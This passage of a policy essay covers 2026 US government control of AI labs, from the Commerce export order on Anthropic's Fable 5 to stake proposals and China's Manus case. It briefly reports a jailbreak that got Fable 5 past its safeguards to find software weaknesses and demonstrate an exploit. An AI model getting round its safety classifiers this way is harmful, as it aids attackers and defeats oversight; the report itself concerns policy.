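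The order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance for new models. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into the framework, but a later clause expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The company says American and British government testers helped it look for weaknesses in the safeguards before the launch.

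The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). It got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding minor. The company reports that, in its own tests, several less capable models could find the same weaknesses and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government has published no assessment for comparison.

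Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the report came from one of Anthropic's closest business partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers may become a kind of regulator, because they host the models and can raise concerns directly with senior officials.

### What Anthropic promised

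Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On the day the controls ended, the company published four undertakings:

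- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
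- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession. Anthropic says the list combines work it was already doing with new proposals, and neither side has published an agreement that made lifting the controls conditional on it. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to help develop standards for security assessments, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so the promises probably helped get the controls lifted. Nearly all of them are control terms, and the closest to a money term is the computing power, which is a payment in kind.

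Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post that Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces. "Approve" is an odd word here, because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of preclearance.

### How an export law reached users inside the United States

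The Commerce Department has not published its letter, so the order's legal basis is partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act is the department's main power over "dual-use" exports, which have both civilian and military uses. Among other things, it lets the department privately tell a company, in what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers.

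Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts legally as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's own country. On this reading, a Canadian engineer who used a controlled model at Anthropic's San Francisco office would be receiving an export to Canada. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that Anthropic's business customers could break the rule too, for example if their internal software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

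Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. Just Security acknowledged that the letters were not new but called this one's breadth "unprecedented". Such letters usually restrict sales to a few named buyers, but this one covered every non-American, including citizens of close allies and people working in Anthropic's own offices. It also applied to models that had been free of export controls earlier that day.

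The order looks like an awkward fit with the statute. Just Security describes these letters as dealing with weapons of mass destruction, whereas the reported worry about Fable 5 was cyberattacks. The letter may rely on some other ground, but outsiders can't check. The act also exempts the department's export decisions from the ordinary statute under which companies challenge federal agencies, so a firm is left mostly with constitutional arguments. A lawsuit might also have been too slow. Judge Lin took 27 days to suspend the Pentagon's measures, and a ruling at that speed would have come nine days after the export controls ended.

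### Security or punishment

The administration said it had acted on national security grounds because hostile users might get past the safeguards, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It gave the public no evidence. Anthropic's own conduct justifies the order better than anything officials said. The company had kept its first Mythos model from the general public because it thought the model too dangerous, and it released Fable 5 only because of the safeguards. Once somebody reported a way round them, a pause to check was a reasonable precaution. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that if a firm keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

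The precaution was poorly targeted, though. A ban on foreigners does not stop an American criminal who knows the same trick, and it would have stopped a British hospital from using Fable 5 to summarise a report. If Anthropic's tests were right, models that stayed on sale offered the same help.

Some critics suspected that the order was a punishment. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions from the first night. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". There were grounds for suspicion, since David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused the company of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael had publicly attacked its executives. Politico reported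 that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

Two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and did not want such control to become normal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes a source who told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Mowshowitz, who dislikes the policy, took this as a sign that its main purpose was not to cripple Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, likewise treated the news as an answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out.

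It is only part of an answer. OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model, while Anthropic received a legal order that took a model away from its customers. The timing may explain the difference, since officials can hold back an unreleased model just by asking. The evidence fits a government that was alarmed by this level of capability and was also quicker to use legal force against a company it disliked, but it doesn't show how much each motive contributed.

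OpenAI restricted its flagship product, GPT-5.6, without any published order, which suggests that the threat of one can be enough. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a similar White House request to Anthropic, which the company could in theory have ignored. The government had no specific authority to block a release, but refusing risked a worse relationship with it. After 12 June, every lab also knew that the Commerce Department could respond to a refusal with an export ban within hours.

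### One government, every market

A foreign government in a dispute with a multinational can shut the firm out of only its own country. If that country accounts for 5% of the firm's profits, the most the firm can lose by refusing the government's demands is roughly that 5%, plus its assets there.

A home government with export controls can cut a firm off from every foreign market with one letter, so foreign income no longer protects a firm as it protected HSBC in 2008. A firm that earns 80% of its revenue abroad is more exposed to its home government than one that earns 20%, because the order reduces foreign sales the most.

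Anthropic also could not have escaped the order by serving its customers from abroad. The order applied based on the user's nationality, so it would still have applied if Anthropic had moved its computers to Ireland. A London subsidiary would have needed staff, and any who were not American would have come under the ban themselves. Sending the model to an independent foreign company would clearly have been an export. A home government can also try to stop a firm from moving away, as China has done.

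The order did not bar Anthropic from selling to Americans, but in practice it closed the home market too, because people could sign up online without proving their nationality. A company that already verified its users' nationality, as some defence suppliers do, could have kept its American customers. Frontier firms now have a reason to build such checks, and a government that could rely on them would find it easier to issue another order.

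The case also reverses the technology prediction. Fable 5 drew an export ban because it was so capable, while Anthropic's less capable models stayed on sale throughout. Capability did bring some benefit, however, because the government wanted federal agencies and companies to have Mythos 5 and cleared it for them before it let the public have Fable 5 back.

The Cairo Review describes the episode as a case of soft nationalisation, meaning growing government control over private firms without a transfer of ownership. It expects the United States to require reports and tests first, then permission for some releases, then close integration with defence work, and to nationalise firms outright only in a crisis. These stages resemble the escalating demands in Vernon's model, except that the government seeks control instead of taxes and shares. The June order departed from this sequence because officials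 withheld permission for a model before they had finished designing the framework for testing it.

### A few months to earn the money back

Even a ban of less than three weeks is costly for a developer, as Ball explained in an essay of 26 June that Willison (2026) partly reproduced on his weblog. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, and the developer recovers a significant fraction of that in the few months after release, while the model is among the best available. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" that labs have.

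Ball's remark about delay applies to both the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6, because *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) names both in its opening and treats them as parts of one "de facto involuntary licensing" system. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies" the government will allow. That number matches the clearance for Mythos 5, which came on the same day.

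Ball had an interest in the matter. In June he announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he was joining OpenAI, one of the two companies under restriction. His point about costs doesn't depend on who makes it, but he gave no figures.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model earns its profit over 150 days, and the daily amount falls in a straight line from its launch-day level to zero as rivals catch up. In total it earns 75 times its launch-day profit. Fable 5 was off sale from about day 3 to day 22, when the daily profit would have averaged about 92% of the launch-day level. The ban would therefore have cost 17.4 launch days' profit, or

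17.4 / 75 = 23%

of everything the model would ever earn. With steady profits over the same period, the loss would be 19/150, or about 13%. Either figure overstates the damage if customers paid to use Anthropic's older models in the meantime, as many presumably did.

If a government closes a copper mine for 19 days, the company can still sell the copper later, but a model's lead over its rivals shrinks while the model is suspended. A five-month suspension would destroy nearly all the value of the model in the example without the government taking ownership of anything. The government would probably owe no compensation either, since American courts seldom treat regulation as a taking.

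In Vernon's account, the firm's investment is also a permanent hostage, whereas an AI model is a hostage for only a few months, until the next one replaces it. The government's leverage peaks when the firm has paid for training and is about to earn revenue, then fades until the next launch. This case supports the timing prediction better than the Pentagon dispute did. Anthropic had already paid for training and launched its model when the new terms arrived, and OpenAI had also paid, since GPT-5.6 was finished. The Amazon report gives an innocent explanation for the timing of the order against Anthropic, but the company was just as exposed.

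Ball's argument is weaker for a delay that applies to everyone. If all the leading labs wait 30 days before each release, none loses ground to the others, and each model may keep its lead for about as long as before. A delay hurts a firm when its competitors aren't delayed too. For American firms as a group, those competitors include the Chinese labs, which a US delay doesn't cover.

### What Washington stood to lose

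Export controls also hurt the home government. A host that closes a foreign-owned mine loses some taxes and jobs. The United States stopped exports by Anthropic, one of its most valuable companies, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion and which had just filed to list its shares. Kahn suggested that the order could make those investors warier, since a company that the government may switch off at any time is riskier to own. Ball made the same point about the whole industry in his remark about data centres. AI firms are building on the assumption that they can sell to the world, and the administration regards the building boom as vital to the economy.

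The ban also cut off allied governments, which were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. At the same time, the administration was loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, a contrast that Ball called "baffling". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers in American labs to return to China.

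According to the Cairo Review, interventions like this one will make open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones. A customer can download an open model and run it on its own computers, where the US government can't switch it off. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could match Fable 5 on the disputed task, so a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could have switched to Kimi for that task the same evening.

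These were predictions, most of them from the first days of the ban, and there is little public evidence that customers switched. The ban was probably too short for many to do so. Anthropic still sold its older models, and a company that has built its software around Claude won't rebuild it in two weeks. A longer ban, or a third or fourth short one, would be a better test. The prospect of such losses still limits the government's threat. Each week of suspension costs the firm more but also gives foreign customers more reason to look elsewhere, so the government gains most from a ban that is short or that it never has to impose.

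### Pre-release review since June

Four days after the order, and before the GPT-5.6 limits, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, suggested that the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI (Brennan Center 2026). The regulation that followed was calmer but almost as opaque.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after working closely with the government. On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The administration finished its voluntary framework on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and went through it with the leading companies at the White House the next day. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for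 such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The framework's contents are known only through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models, meaning those whose developers don't let others download them, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's own staff may have only limited access to it. Limited access could hurt labs, since they use their unreleased models in their own work.

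The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Washington has no authority over them anyway. It might also help American open-model developers by sparing them the delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. By then a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish the rules. The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

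On 29 September Trump published an accord with six companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). It commits them to internal controls on their models and independent audits. The commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

| Company | Known government testing or limits in 2026 | At the August meeting | Signed the September accord |
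|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June; promised early access to later frontier models | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 organisations from 26 June; public release 9 July | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Testing agreement in May; early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber in July | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Testing agreement in May | Yes | No |
| xAI | Testing agreement in May | Not named in press reports | Yes |
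| Meta | None reported | Yes | Yes |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in mid-November, still complained that companies "are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". It called for published hazard levels and independent examiners inside the labs, modeled on bank and nuclear supervision. As far as the public record shows, Congress had passed no such law by early December, and a lab could still legally try to release a model without showing it to the government first.

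## Government shares in chip companies and the proposal for stakes in AI labs

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, President Trump said that the US government might take shares in leading AI companies. The government already owned almost a tenth of the American chipmaker Intel, and his administration had asked two other chip companies, Nvidia and AMD, for part of their revenue from China. The revenue request was a kind of tax and the Intel stake a kind of part-ownership, which are the first two stages of the predicted escalation.

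In Vernon's model, though, a state makes such demands of a firm that is profitable and cannot easily move its investment. Intel was losing money when the government bought shares in it, and the proposal to give the government shares in AI labs came from one of the labs.

### How the oil states raised their share

Saudi Arabia's dealings with Aramco, which four American oil companies owned, followed the model's sequence closely. From 1950 the kingdom took half of Aramco's profits in tax, and in 1971 it raised the rate to 55%. In 1972 the Gulf states negotiated a timetable that was to give them 25% of the concessions from 1973 and 51% by the early 1980s. The timetable soon collapsed as oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. During 1974 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar each raised their share to 60%. Kuwait took the rest in 1975, and Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco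 in 1980.

The jump to 60% came just after a huge rise in the value of fields that the companies had already paid to develop. The companies also had few alternatives, because the main exporting countries were all making similar demands. But unlike Allende's Chile, the Gulf states paid for the shares, and the American companies went on working in Aramco's fields and buying its oil. Abu Dhabi stopped at 60% and left the rest to its foreign partners, so full ownership did not always follow, even in the industry that best fits the model.

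### Intel's grants become shares

In November 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Intel would receive the money in stages as it built factories and began production. It also had a $3.2 billion award to make chips for the military. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion in total.

Intel had lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and had put off opening its new Ohio factories until at least 2030. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel and the government announced a deal. The government would pay the remaining $8.9 billion and receive 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government's were worth

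433.3 million × $24.80 = $10.7 billion.

Whether the government paid for its Intel shares depends on the comparison. A company with no grants would have sold shares worth $10.7 billion at a discount, for $8.9 billion. Intel, however, had already won the $8.9 billion without giving up any shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as common under Trump, whose administration has often taken shares in return for federal money that first came without ownership conditions.

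Intel did gain something, because the money would no longer depend on the old construction milestones, which it might well have missed, and the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. But it received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can exercise only if Intel's stake in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant gives the government some control over whether Intel sells its factories, because it makes selling them more expensive.

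The timing fits Vernon's model in one respect, because the government reopened the terms after Intel had started building on the strength of a signed award. But the model attributes that kind of demand to the firm's success, and Fortune (2026) described Intel as "struggling" when the government took its stake. Intel's shares rose later, during a wider boom in chip stocks. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) put the increase at nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the government's holding worth more than $40 billion.

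The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is doubtful. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give companies grants, loans and loan guarantees, but it does not expressly allow the department to take shares in a company that has won a manufacturing grant. The government could answer that Intel agreed to the deal, and that the power to give grants includes the power to attach conditions. Few people are well placed to challenge the deal in court. It diluted the stakes of Intel's other shareholders by about a tenth, but without it the government might have withheld the grants.

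The government's payments varied in other deals of the same period. In July 2025 the Pentagon spent $400 million of new money on preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed a minimum price for its products. A month earlier the government had paid nothing for a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which it demanded before letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the head office, though the government does not own the business.

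### A share of chip sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments. Tom's Hardware reports that in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from China in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

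Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the restriction began. On the same sales, the government's share would be

15% × $4.6 billion = $0.69 billion.

If a chip costs half its selling price to make, Nvidia's profit on those sales before overheads would be $2.3 billion, and the government's 15% share of revenue would take 30% of that profit. A share of revenue therefore costs a firm much more than a profits tax at the same rate. But for chips that Nvidia had already made and written off, keeping 85% of the price was far better than selling none, so the government could probably have asked for more.

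The government was charging the companies for permission to sell chips in China that they had sold there freely until it restricted them in April. Critics saw a contradiction, because a payment wouldn't reduce any danger the chips posed, and if they posed none, there was no reason to restrict them. Officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That would be a reason to grant the licences, but it doesn't explain the 15% charge.

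The Constitution may forbid the government from charging Nvidia and AMD 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not collect a harbour charge from exporters, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services they used. The 15% charge looks similar because it depends on revenue. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging fees for processing licence applications. The government could have argued that the companies had volunteered to pay, or that chips made in Taiwan and shipped to China are not exports "from any State". Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue but little reason to, since they might have lost their licences even if they won.

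The arrangement remained informal. Nvidia told investors in late August that the government had published no regulation to put it into effect, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. This time the administration used an import tariff, which the Constitution's ban on export taxes does not cover. A January 2026 proclamation put a 25% duty on such chips entering the United States, and new licensing rules required them to pass through the country for testing on the way to China.

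The government's demand rose from nothing to 15% and then 25% in under a year, which resembles the early steps of the escalation the model predicts. But the government also conceded more with each increase. The higher rate came with permission to sell a better chip, and both companies could refuse the deal and sell elsewhere.

### Who proposed stakes in AI labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which first reported the story in June 2026. The discussions centred on companies giving shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to households as a dividend. OpenAI had published a paper in April 2026 calling for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

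Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, announced a much more drastic plan on 2 June. Three days later Trump told reporters that public stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while fellow cabinet member Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

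Early in July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. According to CTV News, OpenAI had also proposed that other American AI firms do the same, though it was unclear whether they would agree. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts a 5% stake at $42.6 billion for OpenAI and $48.25 billion for Anthropic at their latest valuations. Either stake would be worth about five times what the government put into Intel, and the government would pay nothing for it.

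Sanders published his U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. They would have to pay it in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with N shares would therefore issue another N, compared with N/19 for a 5% stake. To prevent avoidance, the bill would apply the tax again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees, and would require large companies with other businesses to split off their AI operations.

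A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put its own representatives on company boards. They could pursue worker welfare or public safety even when that conflicted with the company's financial interests. The bill is closer to the model than OpenAI's offer is because it would give the government formal power to make decisions, as the 51% target did for the oil states.

| Proposal | Government's share | Control |
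|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer, reported July 2026 | 5%, with other labs invited to match it | No terms reported |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of every large AI company | Full votes and board seats |

### How the companies and Congress responded

Most of the industry showed little enthusiasm for government stakes in AI labs. Anthropic had endorsed sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens as general policies, but a person who spoke to NOTUS said it was not discussing a stake with the administration. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected the idea, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had not talked to the White House about it. One AI lobbyist told Semafor that even companies that had praised the idea would make no real effort to bring it about.

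Some of Trump's allies objected too. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026) and warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, thought OpenAI's offer far too small and wanted 50%. The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis called the proposal a "head-scratcher".

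Congress would probably have to act even if a company wanted to give its shares away. The Intel deal drew on grants that Congress had already approved, but the AI labs had no comparable grants to convert. Existing law lets the Treasury accept gifts of shares only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. Trump Accounts are also a poor fit because, until the child turns 18, they can hold only funds that track an index of mostly American companies. Sanders's tax faces a constitutional problem because Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies. The bill tries to avoid this by calling the tax an excise on AI activity, but the companies would surely argue that it is a direct tax on property.

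The talks appear not to have produced an agreement on shares by early December 2026. The last reports with any detail date from the start of July. The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September covered internal controls and audits. Private talks may well have continued, but the public record contains only an offer and a bill.

### What a small stake would buy

OpenAI's offer has an obvious commercial explanation. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A company that gives away a 5% stake comes out ahead if the gift reduces, by ten percentage points, the chance of a government action that would halve its value. After the June export order, that could seem a reasonable trade. But Altman first made the suggestion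 more than a year before the government restricted any of OpenAI's models, so fear of such restrictions can't be the original motive.

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that a government with shares in AI companies might hesitate to impose safety rules that reduced their value. The financial incentive is smaller than it sounds. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits through corporation tax. Of each extra $100 of profit, it gets $21, and a 5% stake would add a claim on

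5% × $79 = $3.95.

A small stake would raise the government's total interest in a lab's profits from 21%, its share through corporation tax, to about 25%. Owning half the shares would raise it to about 60%, which would be a serious conflict of interest. Even a small stake could have a large political effect, because millions of parents would notice if a safety rule reduced the balance in their children's accounts, whereas few voters notice corporation tax.

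Households might wait a long time for any money. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual payment from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, for about 340 million people. But the bill provides that no payment can require the fund to sell its shares, so the companies would have to produce the cash. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects them to pay no normal dividends for a very long time. OpenAI's own documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

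The government could also fund a public dividend with an ordinary tax instead of shares. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax would raise less money if the labs made no profit, while shares would let the public gain from expectations of future profit. But a tax would not give the companies a special relationship with the government that regulates them.

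### Success, distress and payment

| Case | The firm's position | What the state gave | What the state received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia and Aramco, 1973–80 | Very profitable, fields already developed | Payment for the shares | 25%, then 60%, then all of it |
| Intel, August 2025 | Heavy losses, most of its grants unpaid | $8.9bn it had already promised, with fewer conditions | 9.9% and a warrant |
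| Nvidia and AMD, from August 2025 | Profitable, some China sales blocked | Export licences | A promised 15% of China revenue; later a 25% tariff |
| OpenAI's offer | Growing fast, heavy losses | Perhaps goodwill | 5%, if the offer becomes a deal |

Only Nvidia and AMD resemble the oil companies, because the government asked them for money when their product was valuable and they needed its permission. Intel looks more like the banks in 2008. The US government has usually taken shares in companies that were in trouble. In 2009, for example, the Treasury took about 61% of General Motors during its bankruptcy. It sold its last shares in 2013 and lost roughly $10 billion overall. The US government tends to sell such stakes eventually, whereas the Saudi government went on to buy the rest of Aramco.

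The American demands did not come in the model's order either. Nvidia and AMD agreed to the 15% earlier in the same month as the Intel deal, but the first binding charge on chip sales to China was the tariff of January 2026, about five months after Washington took its Intel shares. The AI labs faced limits on sales and releases while government shares were still under discussion. Semafor's reporter suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards public ownership, in which case control would come before money. So far, no single company has followed the predicted escalation from paying a special charge to giving up shares.

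### Takeover or gradual control

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been warning technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Lichtenberg. Most people who have studied the question expect soft nationalisation, a less dramatic outcome.

Cost is one reason for the government not to seize the labs, since it would have to pay compensation. At the valuations behind the 5% estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $1.8 trillion. Rules on testing, customers and exports cost the government very little, and together they can cover most of what officials want. The Cairo Review adds that the labs are tied into contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy, so a takeover would raise questions of liability, intellectual property and competition law that could not be settled quickly. It expects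 the labs to end up like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, classified work and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

The article also lists four events that might push Washington further: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. All four concern security, whereas the host governments in Vernon's model wanted a larger share of companies' income.

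In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argued in August 2026 that the government should take over the labs if investors give up on them. They said this could eventually happen because each model has a short commercial life and faces nearly equivalent free competitors. The government would run research as it runs national laboratories, and computing as a regulated utility. Staff would receive civil service pay, and executives and investors would get no generous payout.

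The plan largely avoids the problem of cost, because shares in a failed company are worth little. But creditors would still have claims, including the suppliers to whom the labs have promised huge sums for computing. The plan's economic premise is also uncertain, since Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter in mid-2026, with annualised revenue near $47 billion. If free models really are almost as good, the public would lose less from a lab's collapse than the plan assumes.

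Civil service pay may be the weakest point of a government takeover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a government could seize a lab and still fail to get what it wanted. A steel mill keeps producing under new management, but a lab needs its staff to invent the next model. Success therefore depends, jhallard says, on a few researchers whose knowledge is hard to write down. Many are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at any time.

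The essay traces an imagined dispute between the government and an AI lab. The government first obtains an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then compels the lab to train a version that no longer refuses certain requests. Work slows and senior researchers leave. Investors become alarmed, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

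This is a thought experiment, and Anthropic's record in 2026 gives it little support so far. About three months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic launched models capable enough to alarm the government again. But the imagined decline begins when officials force a company to retrain a model, and they had not done that to Anthropic. The argument also assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go. If Washington treated every American lab alike, researchers would have to leave the industry or the country. The argument would be weaker still if AI models did most of a lab's research, because a government can seize computers and model files much more easily than it can keep people.

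## China's control over AI firms that try to leave: the case of Manus

A government that takes over an AI lab may lose the lab's researchers unless it can stop them from leaving the country. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI company headquartered in Singapore, for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese officials called Manus's two leaders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. In April the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, and by October they had.

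Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. It is not a frontier AI firm. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Beijing was therefore holding on to the software around other companies' models and the people who wrote it. A Chinese company that trains its own leading models, such as DeepSeek, would presumably face at least as much resistance if it tried to leave.

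### The move to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and soon attracted investment from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley fund, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). In July it moved its head office and its team to Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny notes that Chinese technology companies often do this to cope with conflicting restrictions from Chinese and American regulators.

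By the end of 2025, Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20% a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta paid about 20 times that revenue, which is less expensive than it sounds, because revenue growing at that rate would increase almost ninefold in a year.

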